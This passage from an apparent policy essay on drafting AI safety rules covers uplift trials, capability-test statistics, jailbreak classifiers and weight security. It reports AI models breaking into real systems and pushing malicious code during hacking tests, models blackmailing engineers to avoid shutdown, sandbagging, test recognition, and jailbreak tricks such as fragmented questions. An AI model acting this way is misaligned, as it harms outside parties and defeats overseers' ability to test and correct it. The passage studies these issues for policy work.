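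The null result may also no longer hold. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026) re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing the right DNA pieces for the assembly task, but many of them had ordered several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

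Much of the failure therefore came before the hands-on work, at a step that needs only a computer and where the models often gave bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that novices will fail for lack of manual skill however good the models get. A repeat of the trial might still not find a large effect, because nobody can tell how many of those who chose wrongly would have failed at the bench anyway.

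Trials of computer-based tasks have found much larger effects. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight question sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, roughly quadrupling the odds of a right answer. On a virology test, novices with AI scored 28 percent, while experts without it scored 22 percent. The exception was a long virology design task, where AI made no clear difference, perhaps because all participants had received the key scientific paper at the start.

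The draft threshold is about producing a weapon, so the laboratory result is more directly relevant than the computer result. A drafter should still consider the larger number from the computer trial, because that trial measured the kind of help that participants in the laboratory trial turned out to need at the DNA step, and models have been getting better at providing it.

Amazon used a different design to test one of its own models before release. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it, then revised the plan with the model's help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped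 with.

The researchers decided in advance to count the model's help as material only if it produced a statistically significant improvement of at least a tenth of the grading scale in both new and revised plans. The biology plans did not meet that standard, although experts rated 19 percent of the model-assisted ones as showing expert-level instruction. The radiological plans met it. Amazon then trained the model to address the problem, updated its content filters, and found on retesting that the model no longer exceeded the criteria. The retest evaluated the safeguards, and a rule should keep it separate from the test of what the model can do without them.

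Setting the criteria beforehand stopped anyone from choosing a convenient standard after seeing the results. But these criteria require proof of danger, and their correction for multiple comparisons makes a significant result harder to reach. They would fit poorly into a rule that requires safeguards until testers have ruled the danger out. Also, no one carried out the plans, so the grades reflect only what experts believe would happen.

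### How many volunteers it takes

Suppose that 30 novices, each working alone with the model, attempt a harmless equivalent of the dangerous task and all of them fail. If each had a 10 percent chance of success, the chance of 30 straight failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. That is unlikely enough for testers to reject a 10 percent success rate with 95 percent confidence. The upper bound is the success rate *p* at which 30 failures in a row would happen exactly 5 percent of the time:

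(1 − *p*)^30 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

The bound is about 9.5 percent, just under the threshold. Now suppose that one of the 30 succeeds. The calculation has to include the chance of exactly one success as well as none:

(1 − *p*)^30 + 30*p*(1 − *p*)^29 = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.149

The bound rises to about 15 percent, so the testers can no longer rule out the capability even though only 3 percent of the volunteers succeeded. With one success, they would need at least 46 volunteers to bring the bound back below 10 percent. They should set the number of volunteers before they start, because a developer that keeps adding volunteers until the bound looks acceptable no longer has 95 percent confidence in it.

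By this standard, even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is inconclusive. Four successes among 77 people give an upper bound of about 11.5 percent on the success rate. The trial's core tasks were only part of what an attacker would have to do, so the chance of completing a real weapon would be lower, but the trial does not show by how much.

These calculations assume that each volunteer's result is independent of the others, which is rarely true. Volunteers share a laboratory, a training session, a batch of supplies and, most importantly, a model. If the model gives everyone the same wrong advice at one step, 30 failures may be little more informative than one, and a single correction to the model could turn many of them into successes. The wrong DNA pieces in the 2025 trial are a plausible example. Repeated attempts by the same person are not independent either, so ten people trying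 three times each do not count as 30 volunteers.

Statisticians roughly allow for this by dividing the number of volunteers by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the size of each group that shares conditions and *r* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 to 1. If the 30 volunteers work in six groups of five and *r* is 0.2, the divisor is 1.8, and the trial gives about as much information as one with 17 independent volunteers. With no successes, the upper bound is about 16 percent instead of 9.5.

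Recruiting more volunteers reduces random error but doesn't make the sample resemble attackers. A paid volunteer may give up sooner than someone committed to a cause. No formula corrects for this difference, which is one reason to require safeguards before the evidence reaches the threshold.

### The safety margin

A developer's models improve between tests, so a safe rule has to require safeguards before a model reaches the dangerous level of capability. Suppose that level is 100 on some measure, the best model's score doubles every four months, and the developer tests every six months. The score can then grow by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, between tests. A model that scores 36 today could have a successor that scores just over 100 by the next test, so the rule has to require safeguards at a score of about 35.

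The margin depends on the growth rate and on how long testing takes. If the score doubles every seven months, it grows 1.8-fold in six months, and the trigger can be about 55. If the score instead doubles every four months, and testers need two further months to run and review a trial, it grows fourfold over the eight months and the trigger falls to 25. A drafter should use the fastest recent growth rate on the measure in question and update it at each review.

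This arithmetic needs a measure that can keep doubling, such as the length of task a model can complete. A score of 60 percent on a question set can't double. Progress also comes in jumps, because a developer may train one much larger model instead of several slightly better ones. METR's template therefore requires new tests at least every six months, and also whenever a model's effective compute reaches four times that of the last model tested. Under the template, developers should also plot how scores rise with computing power, so they can predict before a training run whether the new model will cross the threshold.

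A wide safety margin requires many volunteers in a human trial. If a novice's chance of success could grow 2.8-fold between tests, a threshold of 10 percent would call for safeguards at about 3.5 percent. Ruling out a 3.5 percent success rate takes about 85 independent volunteers without a single success. In the 2025 trial, however, 6.6 percent of the people without AI completed the core tasks, so on tasks of that difficulty a search engine alone would set off a 3.5 percent trigger. A margin this wide makes sense only if the stand-in task is nearly as hard as the real one, or if the rule also takes into account the difference from the control group.

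### How tests mislead

Testers most often underestimate a model by using it badly. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out a model's full ability. In the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image, although sending a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong with an experiment. In the computer trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often did better than the novices using them. On one set of laboratory questions, the best model scored about 60 percent by itself, while novices using AI scored 42 percent.

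*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes "agentic scaffolding", software built around a model that lets it plan, use other programs and act on what they return. Scaffolding can make a system more capable than the bare model. A developer that tests a model only through a chat window may therefore learn little about what its customers will be able to build.

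Under METR's template, testers should try as hard to elicit dangerous capabilities as a malicious actor who had the model's weights and code. They may have to fine-tune the model to attempt harmful tasks, run several copies together and connect whatever tools would help. Karnofsky adds that this work needs enough time and researchers experienced at getting strong performance from models. However hard testers try, they cannot show that they have found the most the model can do. Outside developers may take months after release to find better techniques, so the safety margin has to cover some improvement in how people use the model as well as in the model itself.

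Tests by experts using strong elicitation measure what the model could contribute, while trials with realistic novices measure what an untrained attacker would get out of it now. A developer that reports only the novices' result will have understated the risk once people learn to use the model better, but one that reports only the experts' result may impose safeguards against attackers who do not yet exist. The cautious course is to use the experts' result as the trigger for safeguards and the novice trial as a check on it.

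Leaked answers can cause the opposite error, making a model look more capable than it is. If a question and its answer were on the web when the developer collected its training data, the model may have memorised them. The same can happen with people. In the computer trial, some participants found test questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one question set early. If a rule requires safeguards unless testers can rule out a capability, this error is on the safe side, since it leads to unnecessary safeguards. It becomes dangerous when a developer uses the inflated score as the baseline for judging how much a later model has improved.

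Testers can keep their questions private, write new ones for each round, and compare a model's scores on old and new questions of similar difficulty. But outsiders cannot check the quality of private questions. Writing new questions also takes experts' time, and sending them to a model on the company's own servers may expose them.

A newer problem is that models can recognise when they are being tested. The 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. Recognition matters most for tests of a model's intentions, because the model may behave well only because it is being observed. A model that recognises a capability test can still do its best, so the danger there is that it also holds back.

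Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging". Experiments published in 2024 showed that models can do it selectively, scoring badly on questions about dangerous subjects and normally on others. The researchers had instructed or trained the models to do this, so the experiments do not show how often a model would sandbag unprompted. Even if sandbagging is rare, it complicates any rule that relies on failed tests to show that a model lacks a capability, because a model that deliberately fails a task may produce the same results as one that cannot do it.

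Testers can partly compensate for models recognising when they are being tested. They can make tests look like ordinary work by including realistic files and mistakes, though this is expensive and models keep getting better at telling the difference. They can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, where it sometimes mentions that the task looks like a test. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, and if developers train models to stop mentioning tests, testers lose this evidence even though the models may still recognise them.

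Fine-tuning on correct answers is probably the most useful check for sandbagging. If a little training produces a large improvement, the model probably had the ability already. The method works less well on open-ended tasks, where testers may have no correct answer to train on. Testers also have to make sure that the training reveals a capability rather than teaching it. A check that takes less work is to look for odd gaps, such as a model that does well in every branch of biology except those with military uses. But developers sometimes remove dangerous material from the training data, so a gap may not be a sign of sandbagging.

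### When to test, and who should

The tests should start before the model is finished, because theft or misuse by staff can do harm before release. METR's template calls for evaluations during development, before deployment and after it. Before scaling up its leading model, the developer must also produce a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next round of training will not cross a threshold for which it has no safeguards ready. Tests are still needed after release because better tools can make an unchanged model more capable.

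Human trials take too long to run before each release. Companies typically plan to release a model a few days to a few weeks after finishing it, according to METR, and they launched four new frontier models during the eight-week laboratory trial. The trial's organiser proposes running separate trials, perhaps two a year, to check the question sets that developers use at each release. If models with high scores on those questions still gave novices little help in the latest trial, a developer would have some grounds for discounting a similar score until the next trial.

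The trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the usual range for building a leading set of biology questions. Staff time was scarcer than money, since a team of four worked on the trial for over a year. Trials for the higher threshold, which covers skilled teams designing new weapons, will be even harder. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, there is no established protocol to measure their success against, and the research could itself be dangerous.

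Relying on a trial every six months makes sense only if the developer can tighten safeguards after release and the extra risk in the meantime is tolerable. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so the thorough test has to come before release, even if it causes a delay.

The developer's own staff are in the best position to elicit a model's abilities, because they have the weights, the training tools and the most experience with it. But they also work for a company that loses money if the model fails the test. Outside testers have less at stake, but to test capability they need a version of the model that does not refuse, permission to fine-tune it, and enough time before release for a bad result to change the decision. They must also be free to publish what they find, except for details that would help an attacker.

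Companies already give outsiders some of this access. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied its first open-weight model, lists pre-release tests by the security firms Gray Swan and Irregular, including an independent evaluation of the model's hacking ability. METR's template goes further by giving an outside organisation a share in the final decision about which capabilities the company has ruled out. Government institutes may be the best testers where the relevant knowledge is classified, as with nuclear weapons.

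Outside testers can have conflicts of interest too, particularly if they depend on the company for payment or for access to its next model. One of the two funders of the 2025 laboratory trial was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The funders sat on the advisory board and advised on the design, but had no authority over it. The researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, an independent statistician assigned people to the groups, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. A rule can require all these precautions from any tester, including the developer.

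## Specifying safeguards against misuse and theft

Once testers can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the developer needs to know what protection the rule requires. Drafters can specify measures, such as a filter that screens every answer, or a result, such as determined users reliably failing to get help with a biological weapon.

### A list of measures or a required result

A checklist is easier to apply because the developer knows what to build, can budget for it months ahead, and can show an auditor each completed item. But a checklist covers only the attacks its writers knew about, so a developer could complete every item and still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

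A rule that requires a result rather than particular measures stays relevant as attacks change and lets engineers look for cheaper methods, but somebody has to judge whether the developer has achieved that result. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it lists possible measures, but not as a definitive checklist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, approved of the measures against misuse but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

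Anthropic has moved away from detailed safeguard requirements. In October 2024 it replaced those for its level 3 safeguards with a general target and criteria for showing that the safeguards meet it. The target is to make a model "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its dangerous capability. In February 2026 Anthropic stopped defining fixed safety levels for future models. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" about risk. At the threshold for known weapons, for example, they should argue that using the model or stealing its weights will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

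Anthropic explained that specific lists of controls had proved too rigid for capabilities that did not yet exist. It also doubted that one company could meet the requirements it had sketched for the highest levels. It wrote that it could have defined those levels to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewrite, describes another problem with unreachable requirements in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Staff knew that the company would have to pause if it declared that a model had passed the next threshold, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that it had not, although he does not think they made unreasonable decisions. The research organisation GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought it better on balance to be honest about such constraints than to keep commitments that the company would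 not follow.

Like other standards that require a result, the new one leaves room for dispute about whether a developer has met it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what makes a good argument, and it would like third parties to decide. In 2025 it had to decide for itself what "robust" meant. It chose to require significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm, and rejected a stricter reading under which safeguards would have to be 100 percent effective. That interpretation was reasonable, but the company made it while preparing to release the model it applied to. A drafter can leave less to interpretation by stating how many attackers must fail, how long they get to try, and what counts as success.

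### Layers of protection against misuse

The best-documented safeguards are the level 3 protections that Anthropic introduced as a precaution with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a novice trying to misuse the model would need detailed answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. The main danger is therefore a "universal" jailbreak, a method that works on most questions in a subject instead of just one.

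The innermost layer of protection is refusal training. When Anthropic wrote its level 3 standard, universal jailbreaks that defeated this training were easy to find and almost anyone could use them, so the company added protection outside the model.

Its main addition was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read the conversation and block dangerous content. Staff first write a "constitution" describing which uses to prohibit, which are clearly harmless, and which are legitimate but close to prohibited ones. A language model then generates example conversations of each kind, and the company trains the classifiers on them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a design in which one classifier screens the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it, and can cut it off partway through. At launch, the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 covered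 only biological weapons, so they would block fewer legitimate users and give fewer people a reason to look for a jailbreak.

Some vaccine researchers and other scientists need answers that the classifiers block. Anthropic lets these customers apply for an exemption, and staff check the organisation's legitimacy, security and record of following the rules. An attacker could steal an exempt customer's access key, so Anthropic monitors these accounts and pays outside firms to look for leaked keys. The same firms search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

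Offline monitoring examines conversations after they take place. Because no user is waiting for a reply, the company can use slower and more accurate classifiers. These classifiers can reveal a new jailbreak or identify an account to ban, but they cannot stop an answer the user has already received.

Anthropic also pays between $1,500 and $26,000 to people who report universal jailbreaks. If a good one takes a skilled person 50 hours, the top payment comes to $520 an hour. The bounty only works if nobody else will pay more, so the company watches for signs that jailbreaks are selling at higher prices.

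When someone finds a jailbreak, a language model can generate many variations of it for retraining the classifier. Anthropic tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks. After training on variations of the first half, the classifier let through 0.53 percent of attacks in the second half, down from 11 percent. Building the new classifier took less than an hour, though deploying it could take days. The retrained classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5 percent of one set of difficult but legitimate biology questions, up from 17.9 percent.

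### How well the classifiers have worked

In a public challenge, Anthropic asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a model protected by an earlier version of the classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight. These four took at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. Even after getting seven answers, participants needed at least three more hours to get the eighth. The classifiers were therefore far better at preventing sustained help than at preventing a single answer. Anthropic warned that the deployed version might be weaker, since it used smaller classifiers and aimed to block fewer legitimate requests.

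Jailbreaks also tended to make the answers worse. On seven of the eight questions, successful jailbreaks produced less detailed answers on average than a model with no safeguards. Part of the gap probably arose because participants moved on once an answer was good enough to pass. On the remaining question, the jailbroken answers were slightly more detailed, so rule writers should not assume that jailbreaks always make answers worse.

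The first research version of the classifiers added about 23 percent to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38 percent of real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both figures while fixing two weaknesses. Attackers had been splitting a dangerous question into fragments hidden in harmless text, or asking the model to reply in code words that a classifier checking only the answer would not flag.

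The researchers fixed this with an "exchange" classifier that reads the answer together with the question. It took 50 percent more compute to run, so they added a lighter first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to the full classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal signals that the protected model already produces. It needs almost no extra compute and sends about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage.

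The table compares the four systems. A "high-risk" vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
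| Two-stage classifier | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe plus classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The large fall in cost weakens the objection that strong misuse safeguards are too expensive to require. The improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no better than the oldest, participants would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, but they would have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The researchers also changed the questions and payments partway through the series. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Under a rule that relied on the bounty alone, the system would have passed even though better-equipped attackers could defeat it.

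### Why a block rate is not enough

Suppose that a filter stops 99 percent of attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. An attacker who tries 100 times has this chance of getting through at least once:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer bans an account after five attempts, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^5, or about 5 percent per account. But an attacker who can open 20 accounts can still make 100 attempts, which restores the 63 percent chance. Even if each account cost $50, the total would be $1,000, a small part of the $50,000 budget in the draft threshold for biological weapons. The ban's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer stops banned people from opening new accounts.

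A strict ban also affects innocent users. If a system wrongly refuses 0.05 percent of harmless requests, a customer who sends 10,000 of them can expect about five refusals. Banning that customer automatically would be a mistake, so the developer needs to count refusals only within a limited period or have a person review each case.

The calculation can be too optimistic because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from each refusal and can reuse a universal jailbreak once they find one. The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because it treats a single success as enough when a novice might need dozens of answers. In the public challenge, 339 people got one answer but only four got all eight, which suggests how much this matters.

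The percentage of attempts that a filter blocks therefore says little about safety on its own. A standard should measure how often a determined person succeeds with a realistic amount of time, money and accounts, and how useful the answers are compared with those of an unguarded model. OpenAI suggests some of the other measurements, including how many accounts testers can create without detection and how long the company takes to fix a known jailbreak. A clause built on these measurements might read:

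> Thirty skilled outside testers shall each have 100 hours and as many accounts as they can open. The safeguards shall prevent every tester from getting answers to more than half of a confidential set of dangerous questions. An answer counts if it has at least half the detail that the unguarded model gives. The developer shall block any jailbreak within seven days of learning of it, and shall publish the share of ordinary requests that its safeguards refuse.

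The figures are illustrative. If all 30 testers fail, the drafter can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in ten people with similar skill and resources would succeed. If many such people exist, that falls well short of showing that they would "reliably fail", so a drafter who expects many attackers will want more testers.

The time allowed for repairs matters because every filter will eventually be broken. Anthropic expected that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. Over a six-month weapons project, that could mean 18 to 36 days of access. Anthropic's case depends on novices needing continuous help, so that losing access for a week or so would hold them back. But a patient attacker could save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works, or get a complete plan in one session and carry it out without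 the model. Anthropic considers brief help less likely to be enough, but accepts that its protection against this is weaker. A drafter whose threat model includes brief help should set a much stricter limit on single answers.

The same safeguards have to apply wherever the model runs, since an attacker would choose the host with the weakest filter. Anthropic's standard therefore also covers copies that other companies host for their own customers.

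### Protecting the weights from theft

None of these filters protects a stolen model. The research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, catalogued 38 ways to steal weights. They range from exploiting out-of-date software to bribing staff, and even include a military takeover of the building. RAND consulted 32 experts and defined five security levels, each named for the strongest attack it should stop:

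- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state cyber agencies.
- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

A standard that names the attacker a developer must be able to stop comes close to specifying a required result. Each security level also comes with a benchmark set of measures that an auditor can check. This checklist is more important for preventing theft than for preventing misuse, because the result is much harder to observe. Testers can find out whether people can jailbreak a model, but a company that has detected no theft may have missed one. RAND found that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them.

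Anthropic's level 3 security standard is meant to stop criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most insiders. It is also meant to stop states that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that target Anthropic specifically. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new controls. To access the model weights, for example, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access is temporary.

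Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes and an attacker can send out only one megabyte a second without setting off an alarm, copying them would take about 23 days, which gives the company time to notice. The method works because the weights are much larger than the text that customers receive. In 2025 Anthropic called its own limits preliminary and did not yet expect them to make theft very difficult.

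The same month it activated these protections, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. It argued that only a few employees could steal a model, and that large numbers of people were more likely to gain unguarded access through a jailbreak than through theft. Both points are plausible, but a company can fix a jailbreak, while a single thief who posted the weights online would permanently give everyone access to an unguarded copy.

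Higher security levels are much harder to reach. State agencies can use the same tools and undisclosed software flaws against many targets, so each additional attack costs them relatively little. They have broken into organisations that spend heavily on security, including US intelligence agencies. A company could isolate its weights from the internet, but its customers need constant online access to the model and its researchers need to work quickly. RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible" and expected reaching it to require help from national security agencies. Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to become secure against states within about two years unless it pauses development or restricts its models so severely that the effect is similar.

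Companies do not publish their RAND security levels. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 or moving firmly into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for models that could replace scarce weapons experts or automate AI research, but it does not promise to reach that level unilaterally. In April 2026, it announced that it had launched "moonshot" security research projects. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first version of a standard for the highest level, which would at least give companies and governments a common target.

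A drafter should choose the security level based on the threat model. If the danger comes from novices, SL3 might be enough, provided that a more capable thief would keep the weights secret. If the main concern is a state using the model itself, levels below SL4 don't cover that attacker. The drafter also has to choose carefully which controls to name. Karnofsky thinks Anthropic's focus on protecting weights and limiting data flows may have led it to neglect many small, ordinary improvements that would have made the whole company safer.

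### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight release removes most of these safeguards. Users can run the model without classifiers, and the developer has no accounts to monitor or ban. If someone finds a jailbreak, the developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make users switch to it. Users can also remove the refusal training by fine-tuning the model. Anthropic noted that this might make its red-teaming requirement "difficult or impossible" for open-weight models to pass. Protecting the weights from theft also serves no purpose, because anyone can download them.

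The remaining option is to make the model itself less capable of harm. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, or try to make a finished model "unlearn" it. For example, leaving out cyberattack material might lower a new model's score on a hacking test from 90 to 80 percent, which would still be well above the previous model's 30 percent.

In this example, the removal doubles the model's failure rate on the test, from 10 to 20 percent, but cancels only a sixth of the improvement over the previous model. The effect could be this small because hacking also depends on general programming and reasoning, which developers have good reason to keep improving. Removal might work better for a danger that depends on a few specialised facts, such as how to prepare a particular pathogen. Even then, users could restore some of the missing material by fine-tuning the model or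 giving it documents to read.

A rule should therefore not accept the removal of dangerous knowledge as a safeguard just because the developer has done it. Removal changes what the model can do, so the developer should repeat the capability evaluation on the exact weights it plans to publish, after testers have tried to restore the knowledge. If the model then falls clearly below the threshold, the rule no longer applies to it. Otherwise, the developer has no proven safeguard, and a rule that requires safeguards to stop determined users would in practice forbid the open release. This would hurt researchers who rely on open models, but the alternative is to exempt the models whose misuse is hardest to stop.

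## Requiring evidence that the model is aligned

Classifiers, account bans and locked-down weights protect against people who misuse or steal a model, but they do much less to prevent a model from causing harm by itself while its user is doing legitimate work.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, but judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

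The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had similar trouble with Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately switched on internet access. Nobody asked the model to attack anyone real, but in nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. All these tests ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so nine in 43 is not an estimate of how often customers would see such behaviour.

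A model is aligned if it behaves as its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Any model can be misaligned, but one that cannot hack or act for long without help has few ways to do severe harm. A conditional deployment rule can therefore require evidence of alignment only once a model has the relevant capability. OpenAI asks for this evidence when a model reaches the High level for hacking, before large-scale use inside the company. It reasons that a model able to get past monitoring and sandboxes (the isolated environments in which developers run it) could undermine the company's ability to track every other risk.

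Anthropic's threshold for sabotage applies mainly inside AI companies for now. A model that does much of a company's research could manipulate how the company trains the next model, or the evidence the company uses to judge whether that model is safe. A rule that withholds only public release would take effect too late to prevent this, because the company would already be using the model internally.

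### A technique, a test or an argument

A rule could require a named technique, such as training the model on a written statement of principles. An auditor can easily check that the developer did this. The rule could instead set a behavioural test, for instance requiring that the model misbehave in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated tasks. Or it could require a safety case. The developer would then choose its own methods but have to argue, with evidence, that the model will not cause severe harm.

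OpenAI's framework draws on all three. For every plausible known route to severe harm, the developer must establish at least one of five claims. The table summarizes OpenAI's examples of evidence that might support each claim.

| Claim | Possible safeguards | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of autonomous capability:** the model cannot carry out the harm by itself | None, since this is a claim about ability | Capability evaluations show that it cannot act alone as the threat model describes |
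| **Value alignment:** it applies human values in new situations | Training on values; methods that steer its internal workings | Red-teamers look for deception and other harmful acts; past deployments show no significant failures |
| **Instruction alignment:** it follows instructions that rule out severe harm | Training on a detailed specification of how to behave | In large-scale realistic use, it does not lie to users or try to escape its container |
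| **Oversight:** people and other AI systems catch harmful actions in time | Monitoring, human approval and logs that nobody can edit | Monitors detect an agent that testers have trained to be hostile |
| **System architecture:** it lacks the access it would need | Limits on internet use, passwords and stored memory | Testers attack the limits and check whether the model can get past weaker versions of them |

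Only value alignment and instruction alignment are about how the model is disposed to behave, so a developer could satisfy the requirement with a badly misaligned model if it had good enough monitoring or tight enough limits. Allowing this is defensible, because engineers can test a sandbox more directly than a model's values. But "at least one" is a low standard for a model that can hack, since that skill threatens both the sandbox and the monitoring. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the techniques need more research.

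Anthropic recommends that developers make a safety case at its sabotage threshold. This should be a "strong argument" that their AI systems will not carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The argument can be fairly simple at first and rely on what the models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the argument to combine restrictions and code review that limit opportunities for sabotage, tests showing that models cannot sabotage work unnoticed, monitoring of how staff use the models, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or manipulate.

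Anthropic asks for more once models can automate research. By then AI systems may be doing much of the analysis behind the safety case, so reviewers should consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

### The claims in one safety case

Anthropic wrote a trial version of such a case before its policy required one. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of its models contributing substantially to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, expanded the argument to eight claims. These claims appear below in plainer words, each with the kind of evidence a reviewer would need.

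1. **The models probably do not have strong covert abilities.** This needs tests of whether a model can complete a harmful task without monitors noticing, with enough elicitation to show that it is not holding back.
2. **The misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little harm on average.** A reviewer would need a full record of misbehaviour in tests and real use, including the break-ins, with estimates of how often each kind happens and how much damage it could do.
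3. **Severe misalignment that pervades the model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed.** Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training these models received, and an alignment assessment of the models themselves.
4. **Unnoticed severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts would cause little harm on average.** The evidence has to come from a very wide range of situations, because testers do not know which context would bring it out.
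5. **Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment.** This needs measured detection rates for monitoring and code review. Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible harms separately, along with sandbagging spread thinly across many tasks.
6. **Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unnoticed pervasive misalignment.** Testers should try the monitoring on an agent they have built to be consistently hostile.
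7. **The threat models are sufficient.** Outside experts should look for routes to catastrophe that the company has missed.
8. **The risk from misalignment that someone has deliberately engineered is low.** A reviewer needs records of who can alter the training data and code, and of checks for tampering.

Safeguards against a pervasively misaligned model are the weakest part of the case. Anthropic thinks they are only "somewhat likely" to stop such a model, so for that danger it has to rely mostly on the model being aligned or unable to act covertly.

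Some invented figures illustrate how the claims combine. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is pervasively misaligned without anyone knowing, a 20 percent chance that it has strong covert abilities, and a 40 percent chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance that all three go wrong is:

0.05 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.004, or 0.4 percent

They probably aren't independent. A model with strong covert abilities would be better at both passing the alignment assessment and getting past the monitoring. If the chance of covert abilities is 60 percent among models whose misalignment has gone unnoticed, and safeguards fail against such models 90 percent of the time, the result is 2.7 percent, almost seven times as high. Anthropic lists some of the relevant uncertainties as limitations of its case, including that models may have stronger covert abilities, or recognise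 tests more often, than it believes. A safety case should therefore list which of its claims would fail together.

### When training fixes only the test

The best evidence against rules that require a named technique comes from Anthropic's experiments. Earlier research had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried different ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

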